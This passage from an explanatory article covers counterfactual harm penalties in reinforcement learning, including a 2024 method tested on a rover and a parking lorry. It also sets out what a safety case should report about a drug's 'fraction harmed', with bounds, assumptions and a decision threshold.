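In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) penalise only the damage that a default policy would have avoided. Their default is mainly to brake as hard as possible. At each point in a journey, the method restarts the simulation with the same random noise, runs the default policy for four or five steps, and uses a learned estimate of what would happen afterwards. The method penalises the agent only if its own journey turns out worse than under the default.

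They tested the method on a rover driving along a track with uncertain grip and on a lorry parking its trailer. In each test, the best version with a harm penalty caused less harm than the better of two existing methods (2% of runs against 6% for the rover, and 11% against 18% for parking). It also reached the goal safely more often. However, the best version penalised the probability of harm in the rover test and the severity of harm in the parking test. In each test, the other version was no better at avoiding harm than simply limiting the chance of an unsafe event.

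The method can calculate harm because the simulator's random noise is known. It also depends on a good default policy. If the default is to brake, the agent is not penalized for a collision that braking would not have prevented, even if steering would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the fraction harmed to sequences of decisions with more than two ordered actions to choose from. When the agent learns from records of people instead of a simulator, the data again give only a range for that fraction.

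### What an audit or safety case should state

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on a counterfactual claim, readers need enough information to recalculate the result under their own assumptions. Its writers should choose the default action and the decision threshold before they see the estimates, because changing either can reverse the conclusion.

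They should also say which assumptions an experiment could check, as Straitouri and colleagues do for their two versions of monotonicity. The table shows what a report on the drug might contain.

| Item | Entry for the drug |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Fraction harmed, P(Y0=1, Y1=0), counting only deaths |
| Default action | No treatment |
| Data | A randomised trial with 50% survival untreated and 80% treated, the number of patients in each arm, and how they were recruited |
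| Causal diagram | Treatment affects survival, and random assignment rules out a hidden common cause |
| Bounds | 0 to 20%, before allowing for sampling error |
| Added assumption | Survival with and without the drug is not negatively correlated, which lowers the upper bound to 10% |
| Can data test it? | Results for subgroups could refute it, but an ordinary trial cannot confirm it |
| Sensitivity range | 20% harmed at a correlation of −0.5, 10% at 0, 5% at 0.25 and none at 0.5 |
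| Decision threshold | Penalising the upper bound, treat if λ is below 1.5, or below 3 with the added assumption |
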